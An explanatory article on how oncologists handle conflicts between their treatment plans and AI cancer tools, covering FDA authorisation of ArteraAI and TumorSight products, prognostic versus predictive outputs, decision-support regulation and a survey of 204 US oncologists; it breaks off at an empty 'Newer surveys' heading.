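# How oncologists respond when FDA-cleared AI recommends a different treatment

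## What does it mean for an AI recommendation to conflict with an oncologist's plan?

An AI recommendation conflicts with an oncologist's plan when the software's output supports a different treatment from the one the oncologist had planned. The software, a type of clinical decision support, analyses a patient's biopsy slides, scans or records and returns a risk estimate or a treatment suggestion. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has authorised some of these products for sale, while laboratories offer others as a testing service without FDA authorisation. Few researchers have directly studied such conflicts in cancer treatment, and much of the evidence on how doctors react comes from diagnosis and from other specialties.

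A hypothetical case, based on a real AI test and a real treatment guideline, shows how a conflict can arise. A 70-year-old man has cancer that has not spread beyond the prostate. His blood level of prostate-specific antigen (PSA), a protein that prostate tissue releases, is 8 ng/mL. The tumour is too small to feel on examination and belongs to Grade Group 2 on a five-step scale of how aggressive the cells look. A pathologist found cancer in 9 of his 16 biopsy cores, the thin cylinders of tissue that the needle removes. These findings put him at intermediate risk, so his oncologist follows the guideline and plans radiotherapy plus four months of hormone therapy, which uses drugs to suppress the male hormones that help prostate cancer grow. Then the AI test of his biopsy slides comes back negative, which means he is unlikely to benefit from the hormone therapy.

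The negative result comes from a test that the FDA has not authorised. Artera sells it as a laboratory-developed test, which a single laboratory designs and runs and may sell without FDA authorisation. The company's website states that the FDA has not cleared or approved it. The FDA (2025) did authorise a related Artera product that estimates a man's ten-year risks of distant spread and of death from prostate cancer, but its authorised use includes no prediction about hormones. That product went through the De Novo route, which is for a new kind of low- or moderate-risk device with no equivalent on the market. "FDA-authorised" covers devices from every route, including 510(k) clearance, which requires substantial equivalence to a device already on sale.

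### How an oncologist arrives at a regimen

A regimen is a course of cancer treatment that specifies the drugs or radiation, doses, order and duration. To choose one, oncologists first consider the cancer's stage (how far it has grown or spread) and the tumour's biology, which in breast cancer includes whether the cells have hormone receptors and how fast they divide.

*Clinically Localized Prostate Cancer* (Eastham, Auffenberg and colleagues, 2022) sets out the joint guideline of the American urological and radiation oncology societies for prostate cancer that has not spread. The societies amended it in 2026. The guideline sorts patients into risk groups by stage, PSA, grade and the amount of cancer in the biopsy, and it divides intermediate risk into "favourable" and "unfavourable". This patient's PSA, grade and stage put him at intermediate risk, which is unfavourable if at least half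 of his biopsy cores contain cancer and favourable otherwise. Nine of his 16 cores (56%) contain cancer, so his risk is unfavourable. For patients in this group, the guideline strongly recommends that doctors offer four to six months of hormone therapy with radiotherapy. For those at favourable intermediate risk, it advises against routine hormone therapy.

The choice also depends on the patient's other illnesses and life expectancy. The same guideline recommends no immediate treatment for a man without symptoms who has only a few years to live for other reasons. Hormone therapy commonly causes hot flushes, fatigue, weight gain, low mood and loss of sexual function. It can also thin the bones and worsen insulin resistance, so it is riskier for a patient who already has osteoporosis or diabetes. The patient's wishes also matter a good deal. Eastham and colleagues call the decision "preference-sensitive"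 and expect the doctor to find out what the patient values before making it.

Two competent oncologists can consider all of this and still plan different, defensible treatments. For a man in the unfavourable group with more than ten years to live, the guideline offers either surgery or radiotherapy with hormones. Eastham and colleagues report that six months of hormones beat two or three months in five of six trials, but acknowledge that many doctors give four months to limit the side effects.

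They may also disagree about whether to order an extra test. Eastham and colleagues advise against routine use of genomic tests, which measure gene activity in the tumour, and discuss Artera's AI test favourably but only under future directions. The National Comprehensive Cancer Network, a group of US cancer centres, highlights both Artera's test and the genomic test Decipher in its 2026 guidelines, according to UroToday's *APCCC 2026* (2026), a report from an expert conference. A speaker at the conference called the two tests valid but not interchangeable. In October, a retrospective analysis of a randomised trial found that Decipher, too, can predict who benefits from short-term hormone therapy, according to The Cancer Letter's *Decipher prostate test predicts benefit from adding hormone therapy to radiation* (2026). An oncologist who ordered both tests for the same man could in principle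 get one result in favour of hormone therapy and one against it.

### Prognostic and predictive outputs

A prognostic output estimates how a patient's disease is likely to turn out, while a predictive output estimates whether the patient will benefit from a particular treatment. The two need different proof. To check a prognosis, researchers can follow patients and compare the forecast with what happened. To check a predictive output, they must compare treated with untreated patients among those who received the same result. Spratt, Tang and colleagues (2023) argue in *Artificial Intelligence Predictive Model for Hormone Therapy Use in Prostate Cancer* that this almost always takes a randomised trial, because otherwise doctors' reasons for giving the drug to some patients and not others would distort the comparison.

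Spratt and colleagues developed the hormone therapy prediction and tested it on men whom an earlier trial had randomly assigned to radiotherapy with or without four months of hormone therapy. Among men with a positive result, the estimated share whose cancer had spread to distant sites within 15 years was 14.4% after radiotherapy alone and 4.0% with hormone therapy added. Among men with a negative result, the shares were 7.4% and 6.9%, so a negative result does not mean the disease is mild.

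These figures also show how a sound guideline and a sound test could point in opposite directions. Across the whole trial, hormones lowered the 15-year risk of spread from 9.8% to 5.9%, a gain of 3.9 percentage points. About 34% of the men had a positive result and gained 10.5 points; the other 66% gained 0.5. Weighting the two groups by size gives back the overall figure:

0.34 × 10.5 + 0.66 × 0.5 ≈ 3.9

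The oncologist who plans hormone therapy for the 70-year-old man is relying on an average of this kind. Eastham and colleagues define even a strong recommendation based on the best evidence as one that applies to most patients in most circumstances, which leaves room for exceptions. The AI result places him among the two thirds of patients who, as a group, gained almost nothing. The 95% confidence interval for the gain in this negative group runs from −2.8 to 3.7 points, so a modest benefit remains possible.

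### Three kinds of conflict

A conflict is easiest to see when the software recommends a different regimen from the oncologist's, because the two can be compared directly. *Artificial intelligence in oncology* (Colliver, Parisini and colleagues, 2026) outlines a proposed design for a breast cancer tool that could produce such a conflict. The tool would use pathology, scans, molecular data and clinical reports to determine features such as stage and grade, then recommend a regimen and give those features as the reasons. *Perspectives of Oncologists on the Ethical Implications of Using Artificial Intelligence* (Hantel, Walsh and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey that presented US oncologists with a hypothetical conflict of this type.

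A conflict is less obvious when the AI gives a risk estimate that undercuts the plan but no recommendation, because the oncologist has to work out what the estimate implies. Suppose hormones cut every man's risk of distant spread by about a third, roughly the average effect in the trial. A man with a 15% risk would then gain about five percentage points, and a man with a 3% risk about one. One point may not justify months of side effects, but the software's output doesn't determine how much benefit is enough, so two oncologists could disagree about whether a 3% risk conflicts with the plan at all. The calculation also assumes that hormones reduce risk by the same proportion for everyone. Developers build predictive tests because they think that assumption is false. Artera's FDA-authorised product gives only risk estimates, so any conflict it causes is of this type.

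The AI predicts that the 70-year-old man will not benefit from his planned hormone treatment. This is a reason to reconsider the hormones, but not the radiotherapy. The result does not include an alternative to the hormones or reflect how he feels about their side effects. It also applies to only one purpose of the treatment. Doctors sometimes give hormones to shrink a large prostate before radiotherapy, a use that Eastham and colleagues accept even in the favourable group, and a prediction about distant spread 15 years later is not relevant to that use. The oncologist therefore has to be clear about why the hormones were planned before treating the result as a conflict.

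A single report can also contain results that support conflicting treatment decisions. Artera's sample report lists a prognostic risk category beside the hormone result, with a note that separate algorithms produce them. A man could therefore have a high risk, which is a reason to add treatment, and a negative hormone result, which is a reason not to add hormone therapy, the usual choice.

### When changing the plan is a mistake

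A reasonable standard for judging a plan is whether the best evidence available at the time favours it for this patient, given his wishes. His outcome can't show whether the plan was right. If he skips hormone therapy and his cancer spreads, he may be one of the roughly 7 in 100 patients whose cancer would have spread even with it.

By that standard, the oncologist's first plan and the AI recommendation can each be right or wrong, which makes four cases.

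| First plan | AI recommendation | Oncologist switches | Oncologist keeps the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | No harm, since both treatments are acceptable | No harm |
| Right | Wrong | **Error:** the patient loses the right treatment | Correct |
| Wrong | Right | Correct | **Error:** the patient misses the right treatment |
| Wrong | Wrong | One wrong treatment replaces another | The wrong treatment stands |

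The table marks two errors. Over-reliance means following AI advice that is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting AI advice that is right. Changing the plan turns a right decision into a wrong one only in the second row. In the bottom row, the oncologist's plan and the AI's recommendation are both wrong, so switching still counts as over-reliance, but the patient would have received the wrong treatment anyway. The switch can still matter if one of the two treatments is more dangerous.

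For the 70-year-old man, the choice about hormone therapy is close to yes or no. He belongs in one of the two middle rows, unless the benefits and harms are so closely balanced that either choice would be reasonable. The oncologist cannot tell which row from the disagreement alone. How likely each one is depends on how often the test and the doctor have been right in the past.

Some common statistics don't show whether clinicians chose the right treatment. An override, a clinician's decision to act against an AI recommendation after seeing it, may be correct (the second row of the table) or an error (the third row). A count of how often doctors changed their plans also mixes corrections with errors. Concordance is the share of cases in which the AI and the clinicians choose the same treatment, but both can choose the same wrong one. To separate good switches from bad, a researcher needs an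 independent way of knowing which treatment was right.

### Deference and persuasion

An oncologist defers to the AI when they give up their own plan for its recommendation because the AI made it. Someone who cancels a man's hormone therapy just because the AI's result is "negative" has deferred. The cancellation alone doesn't show deference, because the oncologist could have had another reason for it.

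Suppose the AI result prompts the oncologist to reread the biopsy report, and they find that four of the 16 cores, all cancerous, came from a single spot that a radiologist had marked on an MRI scan. Under the guideline, several cores from one spot count as one, so the number of cancerous cores drops from 9 of 16 to 6 of 13, or 46%. This moves the man into the favourable group, where hormones are not routine. The AI result prompted the second look, but the reason for dropping the drug is the corrected count, which would be the same without the test.

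Or suppose the biopsy count was correct. The oncologist reads the trial results, judges that this patient resembles the men in the trial, and tells him that the expected gain is about half a percentage point but could be as much as three or four. The patient decides the gain isn't worth four months of side effects. This is also persuasion, but it rests on the test's record rather than on anything the oncologist can see in the slides.

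Colliver and colleagues argue that a clinician who cannot see how a system reached its recommendation can only accept it without scrutiny or reject it. Their breast cancer design therefore shows the features behind each recommendation. If the software has inferred a grade 1 tumour and the pathologist has found grade 2, the oncologist corrects the grade and the recommendation updates. The hormone test gives the oncologist less to inspect. Tissue images and the pathologist's grade account for more than 86% of its prediction, according to Spratt and colleagues, and the software learned its image features from slides without a pathologist's labels.

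It is reasonable to want an AI to show its reasons, since they let a doctor catch a wrong input. But doctors probably don't always need to see the reasons to avoid simply deferring to the AI. They act on PSA results without being able to retrace the chemistry, because they know how the test has performed. And an oncologist who sees that a recommendation was based on stage and grade can't tell from that whether patients do better on the recommended regimen.

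Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated advice without enough checking, even against contrary evidence. It can lead an oncologist to defer to a test, but an oncologist may also defer deliberately, having concluded that the test has a better record than unaided judgement. If a clerk had entered the man's PSA on the test order as 0.8 instead of 8, an oncologist prone to automation bias might accept the result even with the wrong number printed on the page.

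Whether an oncologist deferred to the AI or was persuaded by it doesn't determine whether the patient got the right treatment. An oncologist can give the right treatment for a poor reason by deferring to correct advice, or weigh the evidence carefully and still be persuaded by a result that is wrong for this patient. The prescription looks the same whether the oncologist deferred or was persuaded, so a study measuring deference has to record what the oncologist checked before switching.

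## Which cancer AI tools has the FDA authorised, and do any of them choose a treatment?

Since July 2025 the FDA has authorised at least three AI tools that estimate how a patient's cancer is likely to turn out: ArteraAI Prostate, ArteraAI Breast and TumorSight Risk. The estimates are meant to inform the oncologist's decision, and none of the tools names a regimen. Other software comes closer to choosing a treatment, and some of it can reach clinics without FDA review, because a laboratory sells it as a testing service or because US law does not count it as a medical device. The evidence on these products consists of regulatory documents, company material and studies that compared forecasts with patients' outcomes but did not examine how oncologists responded to the forecasts.

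### What an authorisation attests

None of the three cancer tools is "FDA-approved" in the legal sense, though people often use the term for any device on the US market. The FDA authorised ArteraAI Prostate through De Novo and cleared the other two through 510(k). Approval is a separate route for the highest-risk devices, such as replacement heart valves, and the manufacturer has to show that the device itself is safe and effective, usually with clinical trials.

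In a De Novo decision, the FDA creates a new category of device and writes the rules for it. In its letter to Artera, the FDA puts ArteraAI Prostate in Class II, the middle of three risk classes, as software that analyses digital images for cancer prognosis. The FDA states that the rules give "reasonable assurance of the safety and effectiveness" of the device for its stated use. A major change to that use requires a new application, so Artera would need one to add a prediction about hormone therapy to the authorised product.

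Clearance means the FDA has found a device substantially equivalent to an earlier one. The FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* (2026), a database entry, records that finding for ArteraAI Breast on 4 May 2026. The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* names ArteraAI Prostate as the earlier device. The FDA compared the two tools' purpose and technology, and both estimate the risk of distant spread from slides of tumour tissue. Its rules for this category also require clinical data from patients whose records the developer did not use to build the software, so Artera had to test the breast tool on breast cancer patients rather than rely on the prostate tool's accuracy.

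An FDA finding that a device of this kind is effective does not necessarily mean that it improves patients' outcomes. In its summary of the prostate decision, the FDA cites the software's ability to separate men into groups with clearly different risks as the main evidence of benefit, because this may help doctors avoid treating too much or too little. The supporting study tested how well the software separated the groups, not whether men fared better when their doctors had the estimate. A study of accuracy may be enough for software that measures an organ on a scan, but it is weaker support for a tool that doctors will use to decide how to treat a cancer.

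The FDA's safety reasoning also assumes that doctors will consider more than the software's result. The agency accepts that a wrong or misread result could lead to poor treatment, but considers the results "unlikely to be the only factor considered while making clinical decisions". An oncologist who drops a plan just because the software reports low risk is therefore using it in a way the FDA did not expect. The labelling must also tell users to use the device "in conjunction with a complete standard of care evaluation", meaning the usual assessment of the patient, and both Artera products carry that warning.

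### Three tools that estimate risk

The three tools differ in the patients they cover and the information they use.

| | ArteraAI Prostate | ArteraAI Breast | TumorSight Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Authorisation** | De Novo, July 2025 | 510(k), May 2026 | 510(k), October 2026 |
| **Patients** | Men aged 55 or over whose cancer has not spread to distant sites and who are candidates for surgery, radiotherapy or active surveillance | Adults who have had surgery for early breast cancer that is hormone receptor-positive and HER2-negative, with little or no spread to lymph nodes | Adults with hormone receptor-positive, HER2-negative breast cancer, stages I to IIIA |
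| **Inputs** | Biopsy slides | Slides of the removed tumour; age, tumour size and lymph node status | Breast MRI, pathology and clinical details |
| **Outputs** | Ten-year risks of distant spread and of death from prostate cancer | Risk score, low or high category, five- and ten-year risks of distant spread | Score from 0 to 100, risk category, five- and ten-year recurrence estimates |
| **Validation** | Retrospective, 886 patients | Retrospective, 1,271 patients | Retrospective, about 2,130 patients |

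HER2 is a protein involved in cell growth that some breast tumours make in excess. Patients whose tumours are hormone receptor-positive and HER2-negative usually take endocrine therapy, which blocks or lowers oestrogen. The harder decision is often whether to add chemotherapy.

ArteraAI Prostate makes its estimate from the biopsy slides alone. The pathologist selects the slides with the highest-grade cancer, the laboratory uploads scans of them, and the software puts the patient in a low, intermediate or high category for each of the two risks. The laboratory can enter clinical data, but the FDA notes that the software only copies these into the report. If the estimate differs from the oncologist's, that may be because the oncologist knows the patient's PSA, which the software did not use.

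Artera trained the software on slides from men in earlier trials and studies, including 1,133 cases of distant spread. *ArteraAI Prostate*, a summary by the regulatory consultancy Innolitics, describes the main validation study as retrospective, meaning that the researchers compared the software's estimates for past patients with what had happened to them. The ten-year risk of distant spread was 28.1% in the high category and 3.3% in the low one. Only 72 of the men were African American, and the FDA advises doctors to consider that small number when using the estimates for African American patients.

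ArteraAI Breast combines its analysis of the slides with the patient's age, tumour size and lymph node status, which the doctor supplies. According to the FDA's summary, the percentage in the report is the rate of distant spread observed among validation patients with similar scores, all of whom had received endocrine therapy. A low percentage therefore means low risk with endocrine therapy, and is not a reason to omit it. According to the same summary, Artera set the cutoff between low and high risk so that each category would contain enough patients for later testing and remain clinically interpretable. The cutoff therefore does not necessarily mark the level of risk at which chemotherapy becomes worthwhile.

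A patient whose score is near the cutoff can also change category when a laboratory rescans the same tissue. In one study the FDA reviewed, three laboratories each scanned 50 breast cancer samples on five days. On one of the two scanner models, 47 samples fell into the same category on all 15 scans. The other three had scores close to the cutoff, and one of them came out low on eight scans and high on seven. One laboratory got "low" for that sample every time, and another got "high" every time. The report gives the score as well as the category, so an oncologist can see when a patient is close enough to the cutoff that a rescan could change the category.

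TumorSight Risk, made by SimBioSys, estimates the risk of breast cancer recurrence from an MRI scan and can do so before surgery. Hall (2026), in *FDA Clears First MRI-Derived AI Software for Assessing Breast Cancer Recurrence Risk*, calls the supporting study a trial. OncLive's *FDA Clears TumorSight Risk, an MRI-Derived AI Recurrence Tool* (2026) reports that the study was retrospective, although the researchers planned the analysis in advance and were blinded. OncLive gives two patient counts, 2,138 from the conference abstract and 2,129 from the company's release.

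Five years after diagnosis, recurrence-free survival was 95.5% in the low category and 89.6% in the high category. After adjustment for clinical features, the high category had about twice the risk of recurrence (hazard ratio 2.18, 95% confidence interval 1.35 to 3.52), so the score appears to add to what an oncologist already knows. But the low category had 1,815 patients and the high category had 323. At those five-year rates, about 82 patients in the low category would have had a recurrence or died, compared with about 34 in the high category. The cleared product also reports an intermediate category, but the published comparison has only two categories, so it gives no separate result for intermediate patients.

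The standard-of-care warning covers the category of software that analyses pathology images, so it may not apply to an MRI tool. OncLive reports a similar but looser condition for TumorSight Risk, whose output is meant to be used alongside other clinical and pathological factors.

### From a risk estimate to a treatment decision

A prognosis can sometimes count strongly against a treatment, because a treatment cannot prevent more harm than would have happened without it:

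greatest possible benefit = risk without the treatment

Suppose an oncologist plans chemotherapy for a woman whom ArteraAI Breast puts in the low category. Among the 622 low-category patients in the FDA's summary who had endocrine therapy alone, the estimated risk of distant spread within five years was 0.7%. If that figure applies to her, chemotherapy could lower her five-year risk by at most 0.7 percentage points. The result conflicts with the oncologist's plan, although the software has not recommended anything. Still, the figure may not apply to her. Doctors presumably left out chemotherapy for patients who looked likely to do well without it, and her oncologist may have planned it because of a feature such as cancer in a lymph node.

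A high estimate is much less informative. High-category patients on endocrine therapy alone had a five-year risk of 7.3%, so chemotherapy might lower a similar patient's risk by anywhere from 0 to 7.3 points. The rate was higher, at 8.8%, among high-category patients who received chemotherapy, probably because doctors gave it to patients with more dangerous disease. About two thirds of the chemotherapy patients were in the high category, compared with a quarter of those on endocrine therapy alone. The confidence intervals for the two rates also overlap widely. The figures can therefore support a prognosis, but not a judgement about whether chemotherapy works.

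### The hormone therapy test

Artera's laboratory-developed test, the ArteraAI Prostate Test, is different from the similarly named authorised product, ArteraAI Prostate. Only the laboratory test predicts benefit from hormone therapy. An Artera brochure lists two more results from the test, on whether a lower-risk man may be suited to active surveillance (monitoring the cancer and delaying treatment unless it progresses) and whether a higher-risk man may be suited to abiraterone, a drug that blocks the production of male hormones.

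Artera's *NCCN Favorable Intermediate Risk Example Test Report* (2026) describes a patient with favourable intermediate-risk cancer, for which the American guideline advises against routine hormone therapy. A positive result in such a man would favour adding hormone therapy that his oncologist had planned to leave out, which is the opposite of the conflict for the 70-year-old with unfavourable-risk disease.

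The FDA has not authorised this test, but its hormone prediction was studied with a design better suited to a treatment decision than the validation studies behind the three authorised tools. Spratt and colleagues used a randomised trial, while those studies followed patients whose doctors had chosen their treatment. However, FDA staff examined the design, repeatability and labelling of the two authorised Artera products, and they have not reviewed the hormone prediction in this way. An oncologist deciding whether to drop hormone therapy will learn more from the randomised comparison than from the authorisation of a related product.

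### Tools closer to choosing a treatment

Radiotherapy planning software produces a plan that is much closer to a treatment than a risk estimate is. It uses a patient's CT or MRI scans to work out how to deliver the radiation, and a clinician reviews the plan. In guidance on decision support, the FDA (2026) classes this software as a device, partly because the plan amounts to "a specific treatment directive". But the oncologist has normally chosen radiotherapy and prescribed the dose before the software runs. For a man with prostate cancer, a disagreement about the plan might be over how much radiation reaches his bladder, but would rarely be over whether he should have surgery instead.

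An earlier SimBioSys product, TumorSight Viz, may come closer to suggesting a treatment. In November 2024 the company announced the product's second clearance and a new feature that "informs providers of evidence-based treatment options" for early breast cancer, according to a release carried by 1stOncology (2024). The company intended it mainly for decisions about surgery. It is unclear from the announcement whether the FDA reviewed that feature. The agency allows a product to combine device and non-device functions, so clearance does not prove that the FDA assessed everything the product displays.

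In December 2026 the FDA granted its breakthrough device designation to xDRIVE, a system that helps oncologists choose drugs for children with cancer. FIU News' *FDA grants Breakthrough Device Designation to FIU-developed technology that tests cancer drugs* (2026) explains that a laboratory tests more than 150 FDA-approved drugs on the child's own cancer cells and combines the results with genomic information. Doctors receive a set of prioritised options within days. The proposed use is for children whose cancer is rare, has returned or has resisted treatment.

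A breakthrough designation is meant to speed a promising device towards patients and does not authorise its sale. Urology Times (2025) reported ArteraAI Prostate's designation on 10 July 2025, three weeks before the FDA authorised the device. The evidence for xDRIVE is also at an early stage. FIU News, published by the university whose scientists developed the technology, reports encouraging early results from a study of about 100 children, but the researchers are still preparing the outcomes for publication. When a child has no established treatment, the oncologist may not have a firm plan that the system's recommendation could contradict.

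### When decision support needs no FDA review

Some software that suggests cancer drugs never has to go to the FDA. In December 2016 Congress passed the 21st Century Cures Act, which took certain decision support out of the legal definition of a medical device. Software qualifies if it meets all four of these criteria:

1. It does not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory test instruments, or patterns such as genetic sequences.
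2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's diagnosis or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional. The FDA reads this as excluding software that gives a specific treatment directive or is meant to replace the professional's judgement.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that they do not rely primarily on it.

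ArteraAI Prostate, ArteraAI Breast and TumorSight Risk all fail the first criterion because pathology slides and MRI scans count as medical images. The FDA's guidance gives several cancer examples, some of which meet the criteria and some of which do not.

| What the software does | Is it a device? |
|---|---|
| Lists FDA-approved chemotherapy drugs, using the diagnosis and a biopsy result that a pathologist has confirmed | No, if the doctor can review the basis |
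| Ranks approved chemotherapy drugs using a database of clinical studies | No, if the doctor can review the studies and the reasons for the ranking |
| Takes the result of an authorised test for mutations in EGFR, a lung cancer gene, and identifies approved drugs | No, if the doctor can review the basis |
| Takes a file of genetic variants from a sequencing machine and recommends approved treatments | Yes |
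| Creates a radiotherapy plan from scans | Yes |

Whether software needs FDA review often depends more on its inputs than on how directly its output bears on treatment. A program that only estimates risk from a slide needs review, even though one that ranks chemotherapy drugs can avoid it. The breast cancer tool that Colliver and colleagues propose would probably count as a device, because it would analyse pathology images and scans before recommending a regimen. A program that made the same recommendation might be exempt if a pathologist and a radiologist recorded the features and a doctor entered them as text.

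To meet the criterion on independent review, the software that ranks chemotherapy drugs should, the FDA says, identify the patient details it used, explain how the developer selected the studies and summarise how strong each one is. The FDA also expects it to show which studies most closely match the patient and give the drugs' warnings and contraindications. In another FDA example, a similar program for depression counts as a device because it does not provide the full study reports or show which ones best match the patient. A program that suggests follow-up after a mammogram does not meet the criterion either, even though its developer trained it on 100,000 cases, because the doctor cannot see which variables most influenced the suggestion.

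### Single recommendations and the 2026 guidance

The FDA issued its current interpretation of these criteria on 6 January 2026 and reissued it on 29 January with a minor correction. The main change concerns software that recommends one option instead of a list. Such software was a device under the previous guidance, from 2022, according to *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026). The FDA still holds that a specific treatment output fails the third criterion, but it now says it does not intend to enforce the device rules if "only one option is clinically appropriate" and the software meets the other criteria.

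So software that names a regimen from guidelines may reach clinics without FDA review. For the 70-year-old man with unfavourable intermediate-risk prostate cancer, the guideline options are surgery or radiotherapy with hormone therapy. A program that listed both and showed the guideline behind them could be exempt. The FDA's leniency would not cover a program that named only radiotherapy with hormone therapy, because it would have chosen between two appropriate options. If another patient had only one appropriate regimen, the FDA would not intend to require an application for a program that named it alone.

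A developer would have to decide which of these situations applies to its software, and that could differ from patient to patient. According to the National Law Review, the guidance does not explain how the FDA will judge whether a recommendation is the only appropriate one. This gap is awkward when an oncologist disagrees with the software. If the oncologist's plan is also reasonable, more than one option was appropriate and the leniency should not have applied. Otherwise, the oncologist's plan was a mistake. By claiming that only one option was appropriate, the developer assumes the other plan is unreasonable, which the oncologist still has to settle.

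The FDA has also relaxed its position on risk estimates. Gonzalez and Newberger point out that the 2022 guidance treated any risk score for a specific disease as a specific output, which made the software a device, and that the FDA has since removed this statement. Its new examples of software it will treat leniently include a program that predicts future heart disease and stroke from a patient's weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test. By analogy, a program that estimated breast cancer risk from age, tumour size and lymph node status might now escape enforcement. ArteraAI Breast uses the same three facts, but it remains a device because it also analyses the slides.

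Law firms disagree about how much has changed. Sheppard Mullin's *"Deregulation" on the Menu* (2026) calls the FDA's actions that month a significant shift, but those actions also include new rules for wellness products and the withdrawal of older guidance on evaluating medical software. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) finds that the FDA has softened its stance on single recommendations but kept its overall approach. The text of the guidance fits Covington's description better. The four criteria come from the statute and have not changed, and software that analyses scans, slides or gene sequences is still a device. But the change could determine whether a developer has to apply to the FDA for a program that recommends one regimen from typed-in facts. Gonzalez and Newberger add that the FDA can still withdraw its leniency,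 which it could not do if it had ruled that such programs meet the third criterion. They also question whether the agency has put innovation ahead of patient safety, since risk scores without proper validation could harm patients.

The FDA also moved its discussion of automation bias. In 2022 it appeared under the third criterion, which covers whether software supports a doctor's judgement or directs it. It now appears under the fourth, which covers whether the doctor can review the basis for a recommendation. The FDA says the bias can lead doctors to follow incorrect advice, or to fail to act because the software didn't prompt them. It considers the danger greater for urgent decisions, because the doctor has less time to weigh other information. Gonzalez and Newberger expect the move to have little practical effect, since a highly automated or time-critical program that failed the third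 criterion already counted as a device.

The new placement shows that the FDA expects information about the recommendation, and enough time to consider it, to protect against the bias. The FDA's chemotherapy example assumes both, since the decision is not urgent and the doctor has the time and training to assess the studies. An oncologist with a full clinic may never open the study reports, even if they are one click away. The program would still be exempt, because the criterion concerns what the developer intends the doctor to be able to review.

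## What do oncologists say they would do, and should the patient be left to decide?

More than nine in ten oncologists in a US survey said they would tell the patient about both regimens if an AI model chose a different one from theirs. They disagreed about what to advise: 36.8%, the largest group, would let the patient decide, and nearly as many would recommend their own regimen. Most of the evidence on this question comes from surveys, so it shows what doctors and patients say they would do, and few of the surveys included a conflict between the doctor's choice and the AI's.

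### How 204 oncologists answered

Between November 2022 and July 2023, Hantel and colleagues mailed a 24-question survey and a $25 gift card to 399 oncologists chosen at random from a national register of US health providers. Twelve surveys never arrived, and 204 oncologists in 37 states replied, a response rate of 52.7%. About 62% were medical oncologists, who treat cancer with drugs, and most of the rest were radiation oncologists. More than half had no training in AI.

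In one question, an "FDA-approved" AI model selected a different regimen from the one the oncologist had planned to recommend. The Hospitalist, a medical news publication, lists all five answers, with some figures rounded.

| What the oncologist would do | Share |
|---|---|
| Present both regimens and let the patient decide | 36.8% |
| Present both and recommend the oncologist's | about 34% |
| Present both and recommend the AI's | about 22% |
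| Present only the oncologist's | 5% |
| Present only the AI's | about 2.5% |

About six more people chose the first answer than the second, a difference well within the sampling error of a survey this size. The order also depends on how one groups the answers. About 39% would recommend their own regimen, with or without mentioning the other, which is slightly more than the 36.8% who would leave the choice to the patient. About 56% would present both regimens and recommend one. Since a patient can turn down any regimen, these oncologists would also let the patient make the final decision, but they would give advice first.

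About a quarter of the oncologists said they would change their plan and recommend the AI's regimen. The published results do not include their reasons, so it is unclear how many would be deferring to the model and how many would be persuaded that its regimen was better.

Oncologists at academic hospitals and clinics were less likely than those elsewhere to recommend their own regimen. They had about three times the odds of recommending the AI's regimen rather than their own (odds ratio 2.99, 95% confidence interval 1.39 to 6.47), and about two and a half times the odds of leaving the decision to the patient rather than recommending their own (2.56, 1.19 to 5.51). The second result is less certain. Hantel and colleagues set a significance threshold of 0.017 because they made several comparisons, and they report a P value of 0.02, which may have been rounded up from a value below the threshold.

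The Hospitalist overstates the second ratio by reporting that academic oncologists were "about 2.5 times more likely" to let the patient decide. An odds ratio is larger than a ratio of percentages when the answer is common, and this one also leaves out everyone who chose the AI's regimen. The odds ratios and overall totals imply that roughly 45% of academic oncologists and 34% of the others would have let the patient decide. The gap was wider for recommending their own regimen, which roughly 23% of academic oncologists and 45% of the others would have done.

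It isn't clear why the two groups differ. Academic oncologists were about twice as likely as the others to have had some AI training (73.3% versus 35.2%), and more of them said they could explain AI models used in pathology. They may trust such models because they understand them better, or because they work among people who build them.

### Explanation, consent and bias

Most respondents thought oncologists should be able to explain an AI model before using it in the clinic. For models that help choose treatment, 84.8% said oncologists needed to be able to do this, 23.0% said patients did too, and 7.8% would accept a model that only researchers could explain. Respondents were slightly less demanding about models that estimate prognosis. For those, 81.3% said oncologists needed to be able to explain the model, 13.8% said patients did, and 13.2% would accept one that only researchers could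 explain. Academic oncologists were much less likely than the others to think patients needed to be able to explain a model (odds ratio 0.25, 0.10 to 0.64).

It is unclear how strict this standard is, because "explain" could mean describing what a test measures and how well it has performed, or retracing how the test reached one patient's result. An oncologist could do the first for Artera's hormone therapy test but probably not the second. Only 45.3% of respondents said they were familiar with clinical decision models. Although 93.1% said they would benefit from training, three quarters did not know where to find it.

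Among the oncologists, 81.4% thought patients should consent to the use of AI in a treatment decision, compared with 56.4% for a diagnosis. Oncologists without AI training were more likely to want consent for treatment decisions, even after Hantel and colleagues adjusted for practice setting (odds ratio 2.62, 1.15 to 5.95). Oncologists outside academic practice also appeared more likely to want consent, but that difference was no longer statistically significant once the researchers adjusted for training.

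Most respondents (76.5%) thought oncologists had a duty to protect patients from biased AI, but only 27.9% were confident that they could tell how representative a model's data were. Academic oncologists were more confident (odds ratio 2.73, 1.43 to 5.23) but no more likely to accept the duty. This skill matters when the AI recommends a different treatment from the oncologist. An oncologist using ArteraAI Prostate for an African American man, for example, would need to know how few African American men its main validation study included.

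When asked who should be responsible for medico-legal problems caused by AI, 90.7% of respondents named the developers, 47.1% named physicians and 43.1% named hospitals. Respondents could choose more than one. These are opinions, and a court may assign responsibility differently.

### What the answers cannot tell us

The respondents were considering a hypothetical case and faced no consequences if they chose badly. Few of them could have used the type of product they were asked to imagine. The survey closed two years before the FDA authorised ArteraAI Prostate, and even that tool only estimates risk. When the results came out in March 2024, Andrew Hantel, who led the survey, said that cancer doctors were using AI mainly for diagnosis, according to Dana-Farber's *Study provides a first look at oncologists' views on ethical implications*.

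Every respondent read that the model was FDA-approved, so the survey can't show how much mentioning the FDA affected the answers. To find out, researchers would have to give a randomly chosen half of the oncologists a version of the same scenario that doesn't mention the FDA. The word "approved" may also have suggested stronger evidence than an authorised tool usually has.

Hantel and colleagues acknowledge that their sample size and response rate were moderate, but they judge the respondents demographically similar to US oncologists. They also warn that oncologists' views on a specific product could differ from these general ones. An oncologist might well answer differently about a test validated in a randomised trial than about a program that ranks drugs from published studies.

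### Newer surveys

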